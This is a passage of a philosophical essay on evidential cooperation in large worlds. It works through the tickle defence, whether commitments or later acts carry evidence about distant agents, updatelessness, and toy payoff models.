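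Ellery Eells proposed a more general defence in the early 1980s. He assumed that a common cause can make a rational person choose an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. If she knows her beliefs and desires, her act gives her no further evidence about the common cause. This knowledge is called a "metatickle". Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, which favours the evidential view, also uses the tickle defence to work out what EDT recommends in medical cases.

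### How an apparent gain disappears

The same reasoning can remove the gain from a cooperative act. Take the dollar game, but let each dollar paid give the other player $5 instead of $3. Suppose that the other player made its decision about committing some time ago, and that it pays if and only if it committed. The agent gives a probability of 0.7 to the other's having committed if the agent itself pays, and 0.4 if it keeps its dollar. The correlation is 30 percentage points, so paying seems to be worth

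5 × (0.7 − 0.4) − 1 = $0.50.

These two probabilities could come from uncertainty about the agent's own motive. Suppose the agent is 80 percent likely to be motivated by devotion to the combined values of all participants if it pays, and 20 percent likely if it keeps its dollar. Suppose also that an agent with this motive assigns probability 0.8 to the other having committed, and an agent without it assigns 0.3. Averaging over the two possibilities gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7 if the agent pays, and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4 if it doesn't.

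Now let the agent find out what its motive is.

| What the agent knows about its motive | Other committed, if agent pays | Other committed, if agent keeps | Net worth of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 | 0.4 | $0.50 |
| It is not devoted to the combined values | 0.3 | 0.3 | −$1.00 |
| It is devoted to them | 0.8 | 0.8 | −$1.00 |

The second row is DiGiovanni's case. The agent still thinks the other player may well have committed, but paying no longer makes this more likely, so paying loses it a dollar. In the third row, the agent's devotion is excellent news about the other player, but paying adds nothing to that news. A devoted agent would pay anyway, but only because it values the $5 the other player gets.

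Even imperfect self-knowledge can remove the evidential reason to pay. The original correlation is 30 points because the act shifts the probability of the motive by 60 points, and the motive shifts the probability of the other agent's commitment by 50 (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). Paying breaks even at a correlation of 20 points, which requires the act to shift the agent's probability for its own motive by 40. An agent that has already spent an hour weighing evidential arguments is unlikely to learn that much about its motive from paying.

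Ruth may learn nothing more about distant agents from what she does in July, because she remembers making her resolution in January and has known since then whatever it indicated about them. She wouldn't learn from giving that she had made the resolution, or from keeping the money that she hadn't. Similarly, a player in the earlier dollar game who is certain of having decided to pay learns nothing about the copy from moving a finger.

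A commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* noted that learning a lot about a partner helps an agent in acausal trade but seems to be harmful for ECL. The table suggests that learning about oneself can be harmful too. Avoiding self-knowledge can't solve this, because an agent that deliberately stays ignorant of its motives still knows that it had a motive for doing so.

### Does the objection prove too much?

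If knowing one's motives always screened off the evidence one's act provides, EDT would give no reason for evidential cooperation. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that knew its own beliefs and desires would learn nothing about the prediction from its choice, so EDT would agree with CDT and take both boxes. The agent would keep its dollar when playing against a near copy, and it would have no reason to make a commitment in January. Eells and Jeffrey welcomed this agreement with CDT, but an advocate of ECL can't.

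Whether the tickle defence goes this far is disputed. Huttegger thinks its most glaring gap is the account of deliberation. Eells's basic argument doesn't make clear whether the beliefs and desires that matter are those the agent starts with or those it forms while deliberating. Jeffrey chose the final ones. At the start of deliberation, an inclination to take one box is evidence that the million is there. Taking this into account may change how good each option looks to the agent, and so what it expects to choose. The agent repeats this process until there is nothing more to learn. Skyrms showed that even this process does not reliably bring EDT and CDT into agreement. Huttegger replaces one of the assumptions behind it and finds more agreement. In his models, conflict remains only when the agent expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

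An advocate of evidential cooperation can answer without relying on these models. Two smokers with the same craving may share nothing else that affects their choices, so once the craving is known, one smoker's choice is no guide to the other's. Two copies in the dollar game also share the reasoning that leads from their beliefs and desires to a choice. A player can know exactly what it believes and wants before it has worked out what to do. When it does work that out, it also learns what its copy will choose, because the copy reasons the same way.

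DiGiovanni can accept this answer, because his second step already allows that an act is evidence about others who decide in the same way in the same situation. He claims only that the agent's motive separates a July act from January commitments. That is a problem for one defence of ECL, not for EDT in general. His position is therefore more modest than the full tickle defence and easier to hold.

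Advocates of ECL should also be sympathetic to his second step. According to *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to ECL by its proponents, acausal influence belongs to particular decisions rather than to agents as a whole. So Ruth can't assume that her July decision will be correlated with a distant agent's just because their January decisions were.

Someone could try to reconnect Ruth's January and July decisions by saying that she is really an algorithm that produces both. Her act in July would then help determine what the algorithm does everywhere, including in January. DiGiovanni rejects this move in other discussions. He thinks it is a substantive claim, and far from obvious, that one should think of oneself as an algorithm over and above one's particular existence in the world. EDT doesn't settle whether Ruth should think of herself this way. It requires her to use her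 probabilities given everything she knows, including what she decided in January.

### Evidence about whether others keep their commitments

The fourth step is weaker than the third. Ruth wanted distant agents to make commitments only because of the benefits of what they would do later. Even if her July gift is no evidence about who committed in January, it could still be evidence about who keeps a commitment in July, or whenever the time comes. The analysis that follows develops this reply and has no source in the ECL literature.

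Use the $5 version of the game again. The agent remembers committing, and gives a probability of 0.8 to the other player's having committed. Nothing it does now can change that figure. Suppose, however, that a player who committed is 75 percent likely to keep its commitment if the agent keeps its own, and 35 percent likely if the agent breaks it. Players who never committed don't pay. Keeping the commitment is then worth

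5 × 0.8 × (0.75 − 0.35) − 1 = $0.60.

So the agent should pay, even though its payment is no evidence about who committed. It breaks even when the correlation between the two players' later decisions is 25 percentage points. With the usual gift of $3, the threshold is about 42 points, compared with about 33 in the basic game. It is higher here because a fifth of the other players never committed, so they have no commitment to keep.

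The strength of this correlation depends on how the agent decides. If Ruth considers only her repair bill, her lapse is evidence about agents with comparable emergencies. But she might ask a more general question: should an agent keep a commitment to cooperate when keeping it requires a sacrifice and making it has already brought the good news? Every evidential agent that has made such a commitment can ask this when its turn comes, whatever its world is like. Keeping a commitment would then be a decision that all these agents share, separate from the decision to make one.

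DiGiovanni's argument is a general reason for lapsing, since none of its four steps refers to Ruth, her car or the month of July. If Ruth keeps her money because she accepts the argument, she should expect other committed agents who understand it to keep theirs too. An evidential agent has to count that as bad news, and it can't avoid doing so by making an exception for itself, just as Dennis couldn't. The news is worse if the argument is more convincing, because more agents will then act on it.

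This reply covers only agents that stop to consider whether to keep their commitment. Those that have bound themselves will keep it in any case, and those that have forgotten it won't, so Ruth's decision is no evidence about either group. Distant agents also have to give up very different amounts to keep their commitments. If Ruth gives up only a convenient evening, her gift is weak evidence about an agent that would have to give up half of what it owns. The reply also requires the correlation to be high for this second decision as well as the first. Two agents might both find the argument for committing attractive, while one is much quicker to find a reason to break the commitment.

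The reply also changes what the commitment is for. If agents can cooperate in July by asking a general question then, they might not have needed to commit in January. An agent that had never made the commitment could ask whether to do what participants in ECL would have committed to, and its answer would be evidence about how others answer the same question. The January commitment still helps by giving agents an obvious common question to ask in July, but it does not give them evidence in January that they can still use in July. Whether DiGiovanni's second step holds depends on how broadly the agent describes its "concrete situation" in its reasoning, and he has not shown that the description must be narrow.

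### Do agents correlate mainly with those who share their values?

If Ruth's cooperation is mostly evidence that agents with her own values are cooperating, she should expect them to spend their effort on other people's values and to get little in return. Cooperation can then be a net loss for her values, even if her decision correlates with those of very many other agents.

In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that ECL may give no practical guidance to humans or early AI systems, and probably none to advanced superintelligences either. He also sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. In a post linking to the essay, he says that he wrote it some time ago, that it "basically holds up" and that he doesn't consider it very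 important compared with other topics.

Jim Buhler's *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* makes a related argument. Buhler wrote it down in June 2023 and published it later, after coming to regard it as superseded by an essay of DiGiovanni's that he dates to 2023 and 2024. In his example, Alice wants to spend her career preventing extreme suffering. She then hears about ECL and wonders whether to work for a compromise between her values and those of her "analogs", Buhler's term for the agents her decisions correlate with. He accepts that in theory she should, but asks whether this would change anything she does.

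Buhler thinks it would only if three conditions hold. Alice must have a non-trivial number of analogs with different values. She must be able to find out what those values are and how common each one is, or at least derive useful rules of thumb. And she must know of actions that serve the compromise better than her original plan. He focuses on the second condition and argues that the agents she correlates with are not a representative sample of those willing to cooperate.

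He argues that correlation between two agents requires more than a shared decision theory. They must also process information similarly enough to reach the same beliefs about their correlation from the same evidence, and they must have received compatible evidence. People seldom meet these conditions. Alice, for example, might respond differently to the same fact depending on her mood, or on the voice and status of the person who tells her. If two agents do meet all the conditions, the most likely explanation is a common origin, such as shared genes, experiences or mental architecture. But a common origin also shapes what agents value, so Alice's analogs will tend to have values unlike those of a random cooperator.

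Buhler compares this to finding two animals that look and behave exactly alike. Such a close resemblance usually means common ancestry, although unrelated species sometimes evolve similar features. He also expects everyone to agree that Alice in a prisoner's dilemma after lunch is more likely to correlate with Alice before lunch than with a randomly chosen cooperator from elsewhere in the multiverse who shares no common origin with her.

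Agents who share Alice's origin should be more likely than strangers to correlate with her, but this doesn't show that most of her analogs share her origin. That depends on how many agents of each kind exist. Suppose that 90 percent of the agents who share her origin correlate with her and only one in a thousand strangers does. If strangers outnumber the agents who share her origin by 10,000 to one, more than nine in ten of her analogs are strangers, but if the ratio is only 100 to one, about nine in ten share her origin. Nobody knows the real proportions, and a universe large enough for ECL probably contains many near copies of Alice as well as many strangers.

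A common origin doesn't guarantee common values either. The people who study ECL all belong to one species, but some care mainly about suffering while others care about art or happiness. Buhler allows for this, concluding that Alice's analogs either roughly share her values or have values that are hard to predict. In the second case, she has potential partners but doesn't know what they want.

Buhler considers two ways to rescue ECL from this, and doubts both. The first is to suppose that those of Alice's analogs who have different values are at least representative of cooperators in general. Buhler replies that they must still have followed one of the few narrow paths that lead to correlation with her, and that it would be surprising if agents with all sorts of values were equally likely to follow those paths. The second is for Alice to try to predict which values the paths lead to. He thinks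 this would require simulations accurate enough to track the effects of tiny differences, and that she would do better to spend the resources on her original goal. He expects that if she doesn't know which values the paths lead to, she is more likely to be a "sucker" who helps agents that give nothing back than to gain anything.

The argument is strongest against detailed compromises, in which Alice has to assign a weight to each value system. It is weaker against rules of thumb that require little sacrifice, such as avoiding great harm to other values for a slight gain to one's own. Alice can follow this rule without knowing how common each value system is across the multiverse, though she still needs some idea of what counts as harm. Buhler doubts that she will find any easy opportunities, partly because he holds that she should assume ECL makes no difference until she has strong evidence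 that it does. Someone who started with evenly spread credences would need less evidence to adopt a few such rules.

Buhler also argues that correlation is fragile. On an ambitious day, faced with a prisoner's dilemma, he would look for the conditions under which two decisions correlate, adjust his credence, and calculate whether to cooperate. On a lazy day, he would assume there was no correlation and defect. So he may not be correlated even with a slightly different version of himself. This makes ECL look weaker, but it doesn't by itself show that correlation follows values, since the lazy Buhler has the same values as the ambitious one. Fragility lowers an agent's correlation with agents of every kind, and it favours those who share its values only if their correlation falls less. In the extreme case, where only exact copies in identical surroundings correlate, every remaining partner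 shares the agent's values.

Buhler simplifies by treating two decisions as either entangled or not. If correlation came in degrees, being lazy one day in five would weaken the link between two versions of him without destroying it. He notes that even a tiny proportion of analogs with different values might produce large gains if there are enormously many analogs in total, though he suspects there are counterarguments.

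Advocates of ECL reply that a shared decision theory may be enough to correlate agents' decisions, as Oesterheld is inclined to think. People with quite different values seem to hold similar views on decision theory, and if their decisions depend mainly on those views, the decisions should be correlated even when their values differ.

The observation about people is relevant but limited. It suggests that a person's values don't determine which decision theory they accept. Buhler argues that people who accept the same theory can still choose very differently, and agreement in a seminar is poor evidence that two people would act alike when cooperation requires a large sacrifice. But the differences he mentions, such as mood and tone of voice, could just as easily lead two people with the same values to act differently.

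The dispute is over what role values play in a decision. Agents with different values might follow the same reasoning, each asking whether cooperation would serve its own values. In that case, their decisions can be correlated almost as strongly as those of agents who share values. Alternatively, values might affect the reasoning itself, for example by making an agent look harder for flaws in an argument when its conclusion is unwelcome. The same upbringing might also produce both an agent's values and its habits of thought. In either case, correlation would be concentrated among agents who share values.

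Both are probably true to some extent, and the balance may differ between committing and acting. When an agent considers a general commitment, it doesn't yet know what it will have to give up, so its particular values have much less influence than they do later, when it has to act. For example, the agent who cares only about suffering might discover a group of creatures in terrible pain after it has begun to found its happy society. If it abandons the society to help them, its reason for doing so would move other suffering reducers but not the art lover. Its decision is then evidence mainly about agents who share its values, even if its original commitment was evidence about a much more varied group.

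## Committing before or after learning one's position

Cooperation is easier when an agent first considers a general commitment while it still knows little about its position. Under EDT, some of what it learns later can remove its reason to help anyone.

### What learning does to a correlation

In the dollar game with a correlation of 50 percentage points, a player expects to gain 50 cents by paying. Suppose that before choosing, it sees that the other player has paid. The probability that the other paid is now 100 percent whatever the player does, so the correlation is zero and paying loses it a dollar. The same happens if it sees that the other has kept its dollar. The players are as alike as before, but a player's choice can't be evidence about something it already knows.

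Learning how alike the players are is different, and an agent may even want to pay for this information. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* considers a version of the dollar game in which each player can first press a button to learn more about the correlation. Suppose the button is equally likely to reveal a correlation of 50 points or one of 10. Without pressing it, the players can only go by the average of 30 points, at which paying loses 10 cents. If both press and then pay only when they see the higher figure, each gains 0.5 × (0.5 × 3 − 1) = $0.25 before the price of the button, so both should press if it costs less than 25 cents.

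Information like this can raise or lower a correlation, but it leaves the average unchanged. Suppose one agent chooses between *x* and *y*, and let *d* be the amount by which *x* raises the probability that another agent does *x′*. Then for any evidence *e* whose probability is the same under *x* and *y*,

Σ P(e) [P(x′ | x, e) − P(x′ | y, e)] = d.

The condition fails if *e* is the other agent's choice or an effect of that choice, such as seeing that agent's dollar. Finnveden assumes that the condition holds for every other *e*, which excludes cases where agents predict one another.

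It also matters whose choice an agent learns about. In another of his examples, Alice, Bob and Carol stand in a circle, and each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on their right. Before deciding, each learns whether that person paid. Alice therefore knows whether Carol, on her right, paid, so her own choice is hardly any evidence about Carol's. But only Bob, on her left, can send Alice money, and she doesn't know whether he will, so sending money to Carol can still be evidence that he will.

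*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* raises the possibility that distant superintelligences, artificial minds far more capable than humans, already know everything about us. Our actions would then be fixed from their point of view, so they could not influence what we do. On Finnveden's reasoning, this weakens our reason to help them, because an agent should help those whose choices are evidence about its own choices.

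This has a strange consequence for what an agent should investigate. Suppose the three can each pay $1 to send $3 to anyone in the circle. Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Carol's and Carol's about Alice's, with a correlation of 50 points in each case and none in the other direction. For 10 cents, a player can find out whether any one of these correlations is really 100 percent or zero. Alice's expected gains, if Bob follows the corresponding policy whenever she influences him, are:

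| Alice's policy | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Pay Carol without checking anything | $0.50 |
| Check whether her choice is evidence about Bob's, and pay Carol only if it is | $0.15 |
| Check whether Carol's choice is evidence about hers, and pay Carol only if it is | $0.90 |

Alice does badly if she checks whether she can influence Bob, because Bob would then check whether he can influence Carol, and half the time he would find that he can't and send Alice nothing. If they both check who can influence them, Bob pays Alice in exactly the cases where her choice influences his. So Alice should investigate who can influence her and never ask whom she can influence, unless the answers to the two questions are connected. Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild" and is still puzzled by it, though he is reassured that the two questions have the same answer in symmetrical cases, like the dollar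 game with a button.

### Two civilisations

An agent can also lose its reason to cooperate by learning about its own position. Finnveden describes two agents who each think they have a 50 percent chance of gaining power. They could agree that if only one of them gains power, that one will help the other. The figures below are illustrative and are not Finnveden's.

Civilisations A and B have different values. Each keeps control of its future with probability one half, independently of the other. If only one keeps control, it can give up 10 units by its own values to provide 30 units by the other's. Before either knows whether it will keep control, A considers a binding commitment to do this. A believes that B is 50 percentage points more likely to commit if A does.

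| Outcome | Probability | What committing changes, by A's values |
|---|---|---|
| Both survive | 1/4 | 0 |
| Only A survives | 1/4 | −10 |
| Only B survives | 1/4 | 0.5 × 30 = +15 |
| Neither survives | 1/4 | 0 |

The commitment is worth 0.25 × (0.5 × 30 − 10) = 1.25 units, so A should make it.

Now suppose A made no commitment and learns that it has survived and B has failed. A would lose 10 units by helping, and B can't return them. A may still not know whether B committed, so its choice could still be evidence about B's. But that evidence no longer matters to A, because B will never be able to act on a commitment. Learning only that it had survived would have had the same effect, since B helps A only if A fails.

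Partial information has a smaller effect of the same kind. If A puts its own chance of survival at *q* and B's at one half, committing is worth 7.5 − 12.5*q* units, provided the correlation stays at 50 points. This value falls to zero when *q* is 60 percent. Even a moderately confident civilisation therefore has no reason to commit, while its weaker partner would be more eager to commit than before.

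A very large universe can restore the reason to help. It probably contains many such pairs, and in some of them the survivor has B's values and the civilisation that failed had A's. A's decision to help is then evidence that those survivors help too. If there is one such survivor, A gives up 10 units and expects 30 units multiplied by the correlation between their decisions in return, so helping is worthwhile if the correlation exceeds one third. If there are several, A's correlations with them need only add up to more than one third. This calculation leaves out survivors who share A's values. If A's help is evidence that they help too, each of them gives up 10 units that A would have liked them to keep.

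With one partner, the threshold for committing beforehand is also one third, because 0.25 × (30c − 10) is zero when c = 1/3. Committing early therefore requires as strong a correlation as waiting does. Its advantage is that the correlation may be stronger before the civilisations learn their positions. If so, an evidential civilisation could gain by binding itself early, even though it would refuse to help if it waited.

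### Updatelessness

Some decision theories recommend helping even if the survivor made no commitment and has no counterparts elsewhere. Let *e* be everything an agent knows when it acts. Ordinary EDT takes the available act *a* with the highest value of

Σ P(o | a, e) u(o).

DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, calls this the "updateful" version. An updateless evidential agent first finds the policy π with the highest value of

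Σ P(o | π) u(o),

where P is a prior, a set of probabilities that does not take *e* into account. The agent then does whatever π prescribes for an agent that knows *e*. It still uses its evidence to tell which situation it is in, but it does not drop the other situations from the sum. So when A survives alone, it continues to count the case in which only B survived.

Meacham's cohesive choice is an updateless rule. Unlike a resolute agent, an updateless agent does not need to have made a plan earlier. But a commitment depends on what the agent believes when making it, and covers only the situations the agent meant it to cover. In the case with only two civilisations, updatelessness and commitment differ when a survivor has never thought about cooperation before.

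| Surviving civilisation | Considered cooperation before learning its fate | First considers it after surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Follows EDT and can't bind itself | Keeps its 10 units | Keeps its 10 units |
| Follows EDT and binds itself when that pays | Helps | Keeps its 10 units |
| Updateless | Helps | Helps |

DiGiovanni defends the middle row. He thinks an agent should commit if it can, but that an agent without a commitment has no reason to decide as if it were still in its earlier position. His main example comes from the philosopher R. A. Briggs. Scientists toss a fair coin on Sunday and put a woman called Beauty to sleep. They wake her once if the coin landed heads and twice if it landed tails, and she can't tell the awakenings apart. On Sunday she can accept a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. At each awakening she can accept a bet that loses $20 on heads and wins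 $5 on tails. The scientists add a few cents in her favour to each bet.

The Sunday bet is slightly better than fair. When Beauty wakes, she considers tails twice as likely as heads, because tails leads to two awakenings. She also expects to make the same choice at both awakenings, so accepting brings her $10 in total if the coin landed tails. The waking bet's expected value is (2/3) × 10 − (1/3) × 20 = $0, plus the few cents, so she accepts it. But the two bets together lose her about $5 whichever way the coin landed.

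Many people take this as proof that something is wrong with her beliefs or with EDT. DiGiovanni answers that if Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, EDT tells her to take only the first bet, so nobody can exploit her. If she can't, she faces a new choice when she wakes. She has good grounds to think the coin landed tails, and a world where it landed heads may not exist. He sees no reason for her to give that world the weight it had on Sunday, though he grants that he can't refute someone who regards updatelessness as a basic principle.

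The example supports his claim that EDT is consistent, because "commit" and "accept the bet" are different options available at different times. It doesn't show that Beauty is right to take the second bet if she couldn't commit beforehand. That depends on whether she should judge a choice by what she now believes or by how well the whole policy does. People who disagree about this will also disagree about whether a civilisation that first hears of cooperation after surviving should cooperate.

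In comments on related posts, DiGiovanni argues that agents that do well by keeping their deals learn a narrower lesson than to be updateless. They learn that an agent benefits from being the kind that others treat better after observing it. It doesn't follow that an agent benefits from doing what would have helped if others had been able to observe its commitment, when they couldn't. Distant agents will never see whether A kept its side of a deal, so a long record of honest dealing with neighbours is little reason to expect A to help them.

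A civilisation that could redesign itself might not choose full updatelessness either. In one of Finnveden's examples, Alice and Bob each choose a successor, and the successors then play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other $10. Each successor can be an updateless agent or a program that always keeps its dollar. Two updateless successors would almost certainly act alike. But Alice thinks her choice of successor is no evidence about Bob's choice or what his successor will do. She thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Bob will choose the updateless agent, which would pay. Her expected payoff is then 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 if she chooses the updateless agent and $5 if she chooses the program, so she chooses the program.

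Finnveden suspects that this result is general. An evidential agent would want its successor to help those the agent was correlated with when it made the choice, and to ignore the successor's own correlations. The successor should keep gathering evidence about who those original partners were. Finnveden doesn't know exactly what algorithm would do this.

A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* makes a stronger case for becoming updateless. An agent may not want to commit to a specific policy now, because its later self will have more computing power and could work out a better one. The agent could instead make itself updateless and let its later self choose the policy that is best from the earlier standpoint. The commenter expects this situation to be common, so most agents in the universe may end up updateless. That would make an early commitment less necessary, but the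 reasoning covers only an agent's wish for its later selves to serve its present aims. Finnveden's example shows that the same wish can lead an agent to reject a successor that is generous to strangers.

### The case for committing early

*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* suggests that we might need to make some commitments early to get the full benefit of ECL, because our influence on other agents may decline over time. Participants may also need to consider when to stop learning about other civilisations. Finnveden's result about successors supports committing early, because what a commitment indicates about other agents depends on how correlated the agent is with them when it commits. If A waits until its decisions are only weakly correlated with anyone else's, it can still bind itself, but doing so is no longer evidence that many others will do the same.

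Finnveden also compares ECL to a market. Traders who learn how much each item is worth can allocate the items better, but this knowledge also shifts bargaining power between them, which traders who dislike risk would rather avoid. He speculates that it might be best for everyone to commit to their current estimates of one another's bargaining power and only then investigate what the goods are worth, though he says he hasn't shown this to be optimal. Learning could then make cooperation more productive without giving the winners a reason to withdraw.

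An agent that cannot bind itself has more reason to be careful about what it learns. Suppose Alice expects to follow ordinary EDT tomorrow. Evidence about who could influence her today is useful only if it also bears on who can influence her tomorrow, because otherwise tomorrow's Alice would not act on it. Today's Alice also has no interest in evidence that bears only on tomorrow's correlations, because it may lead her later self to help agents from whom she now expects nothing.

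Agents that can observe one another sometimes have another reason to commit early. In a "commitment race", each tries to be the first to commit to a tough demand, so that the others will see it and give way. A comment under the FAQ says that commitment races seem to make little sense for ECL on its own. Distant agents can't see who committed first, so committing early puts no pressure on them. Under ECL, the only reason to commit early is what the agent, and agents like it, are about to learn.

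Chi Nguyen, a co-author of *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, doubts in the comments that an explicit early commitment is necessary. Nguyen considers civilisations that have not yet built superintelligent AI. Some will give it the goals they intend and others will fail, and those that succeed could partly pursue the values of those that failed. This resembles the case of A and B. Nguyen is unsure whether people have to commit to such a plan "spiritually" before they know how their own attempt turns out. Updatelessness might make this unnecessary, because a successful civilisation would see that helping had been the right policy and adopt it retroactively. The value lost by waiting might also be negligible.

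Retroactive adoption works if the successful civilisation is updateless. One that follows ordinary EDT will help only if it is sufficiently correlated with survivors elsewhere. So an explicit commitment matters mainly for a civilisation that follows EDT and whose correlations are strong enough to justify helping before it learns its fate but too weak afterwards. Nobody has shown how common such civilisations are.

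Such a civilisation can't rely on a private resolution. DiGiovanni considers two developers who race to build powerful AI, each intending to share control if it wins, and calls that intention "cheap talk" because the winner will have no incentive to share.

### The cost of binding oneself to a mistake

The commitment therefore has to bind, and a binding commitment is harmful if the argument for it is wrong. This danger is why DiGiovanni is reluctant to change his values irreversibly. The civilisation example can give a rough idea of how much doubt would make binding a mistake. Suppose A thinks there is some chance that the argument for ECL is mistaken and the right correlation is zero. In that case, A would lose 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 units on average by binding itself. It could instead wait until it has settled whether the argument is sound, still without knowing who will survive, but by then the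 correlation will have fallen from 50 points to 40. These figures are also only illustrative.

| Chance that the argument is mistaken | Bind now | Wait, then bind if the argument is sound | Bind now, with release if the argument proves mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.45 | 1.13 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.88 |

Waiting becomes better than binding unconditionally once the doubt exceeds about 23 percent, and many people who have studied ECL probably have more doubt than that. The commitment with a release clause is best in every row, but it is the hardest to make. The clause has to apply only if the argument is bad, and a survivor that wants to keep its 10 units has a motive to find fault with the argument. If A releases itself for that reason, it should expect other survivors to do the same.

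In his CLR post on cooperation heuristics, Lukas Gloor considers a conditional commitment of this kind, though he warns that his discussion of updatelessness is probably confused in parts. He starts with two brothers sharing a pizza, one of whom is much hungrier and likes pizza more. An equal split seems fair, but before knowing which brother would be hungrier, each could have expected to do better by agreeing to give that brother more. Under an updateless compromise, they would divide the pizza that way even though they never made the agreement. Applied to ECL, this would mean weighing value systems as they looked before anyone knew which were easy to promote or well placed.

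Gloor is sceptical that humans can reason like this, or would follow through after learning that they were on the losing side. He also thinks there is no true original position to return to, because even someone who has hardly thought about the matter will have a rough idea whether their values would benefit. If they commit because they have a good feeling about it, they can't expect agents without that feeling to commit as well. In the example of A and B, a civilisation that puts its chance of survival at 65 percent is in a different position from one that puts it at 45 percent, although neither knows its fate. Their decisions may therefore be only weakly correlated, even if both describe the commitment in the same way.

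An agent could go back further, to a prior with no information about who holds which values, but Gloor says he doesn't understand how such a prior would work. He thinks it might be reasonable to commit now to having precommitted. The agent would act as if it had bound itself earlier, provided it concludes on reflection that binding itself would have been rational. This postpones the hard questions while keeping the benefits of ignorance, but it relies on the later agent to answer them honestly when it already knows which answers favor it.

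A more general weakness of updatelessness is that the agent's policy depends entirely on its prior. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, accepts that updatelessness is exactly what an agent needs if it only wants to maximise expected value by some prior. But he thinks updateless agents will probably do worse on average in complex environments. They may have "trapped priors", initial beliefs that keep them on a bad policy whatever they observe, and they may fail to coordinate more often. For example, if A's prior greatly overestimates how many civilisations reason as A does, an updateless A will keep helping on the basis of that estimate even after finding good evidence that hardly any do, unless its policy allowed for such evidence from the start.

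Two participants in *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior* debate this last condition. One thinks that trapped priors come from a faulty way of forming beliefs, and that updatelessness would cure it. The other grants that it helps if a prior includes the possibility that it is missing something, but says that "eventually your prior needs to end", and that in a world with many agents it will end long before anyone knows enough to make a permanent commitment. This problem is especially severe for a civilisation choosing a policy towards distant strangers, because its prior has to cover agents it has never observed and may not be able to imagine.

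## How the two readings change what evidential cooperation recommends

A commitment and a particular act can provide different evidence about other agents. Whether this changes what an agent should do depends on how the gains and losses add up over a large population. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, by Chi Nguyen with Will Aldred, contains a toy model that makes these sums easy.

### A million agents

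The model has a million agents. The deciding agent is one of 10,000 who share the same values, and the other 990,000 want things that are neither good nor bad by those values. Each agent can produce either $1 worth of what it values or $3 worth spread evenly across what all million agents value. The deciding agent's group is one percent of the population, so 3 cents of every $3 goes to what that group values.

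The agent's choice raises the probability that each agent with its values chooses alike by 0.002. For agents with other values, the figure is 0.001. If the agent takes the dollar for its own values, it can expect them to gain that dollar plus

9,999 × 0.002 × $1 ≈ $20,

or about $21 in all. If it spreads the $3, the expected gain to its values has three parts:

- 3 cents from its own $3.
- 9,999 × 0.002 × $0.03 ≈ $0.60 from agents who share its values.
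- 990,000 × 0.001 × $0.03 ≈ $29.70 from agents who don't.

These add up to about $30, so the agent should spread its money. Nearly all of the $30 comes from agents with different values, whereas agents who share its values provide nearly all of the $21.

If the correlation with agents who have different values is 0.0002 instead of 0.001 and nothing else changes, the last item falls to $5.94 and spreading the money yields about $6.60, much less than the other option's $21. The two options are equally good when that correlation is near 0.0007, about a third of the correlation with agents who share the agent's values. This variation and the others below are illustrative calculations and don't come from Nguyen and Aldred.

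Changing both correlations in the same proportion has much less effect on the choice.

| Correlation, same values | Correlation, different values | Dollar for own values | $3 spread over all values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.001 | $21.00 | $30.33 |
| 0.002 | 0.0002 | $21.00 | $6.57 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | $200.98 | $303.03 |
| 0.0002 | 0.0001 | $3.00 | $3.06 |
| 0.00002 | 0.00001 | $1.20 | $0.33 |

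In a large population, almost everything the agent gains or loses comes through other agents, whichever option it takes. Halving both correlations therefore roughly halves both totals, and the better option stays the same. The exception is the bottom row, where the correlations are so weak that the agent's own dollar, which is certain whatever the correlations, makes up most of the first total. But if the population were a thousand times larger, with the same proportion sharing the agent's values, those correlations would again give totals of about $201 and $303.

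In the two-player dollar game, an act is not worth doing if its correlation with the other player's act is too low. But in a very large universe, an act can be worth doing even if only a tiny fraction of agents face a similar decision, as long as those agents are numerous in absolute terms and include enough with other values. The act reading threatens ECL only if the correlation with agents who have other values falls faster than the correlation with agents who share one's own.

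The correlations may well differ between a general commitment and a later act, since an agent's own values probably influence a definite sacrifice more than a general commitment. Suppose the commitment has the correlations in the top row and the later act has those in the second. An evidential agent then gains by committing but loses by acting, so the commitment produces nothing unless something makes the agent follow through. The commitment loses its advantage over the act if agents make it only because they suspect their values are popular.

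Lapses have much the same effects here as in the dollar game. If agents that lapse take the dollar for their own values, and everyone follows through 20 percent of the time, the gain from committing is a fifth of the $9.33 difference in the top row, or about $1.87. But if agents with the same values always keep the commitment while the others keep it half the time, committing yields about $15.50 instead of $30, which is less than the $21 from not committing.

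Nguyen and Aldred point out several limits of their model. A value system with very few adherents does better if they always keep to their own values, because it gets so little from each $3 that others spread. With the correlations in the top row, this applies to groups of fewer than about 1,000. The model nevertheless assumes that cooperation by anyone, including members of these groups, makes cooperation by everyone more likely. Once more than a third of all agents share the agent's values, spreading the money is better even without correlation, because over a dollar of each $3 goes to those values directly. The model also leaves out that agents can probably produce more value for one another when their values are more varied. In some models, this effect determines whether having more agents with one's own values is a reason for or against cooperating.

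The $3 figure also depends on agents knowing how to help one another. If they misjudge what others want and a third of the value is lost, spreading the money yields about $20 and is no longer worthwhile. Nguyen and Aldred expect agents to be fairly competent, partly because one can help others without knowing their exact values. For example, most agents who think about ECL probably prefer more resources to fewer. An agent's own incompetence matters even if it benefits only from the others' help, because agents who expect to receive useless help have no reason to take part.

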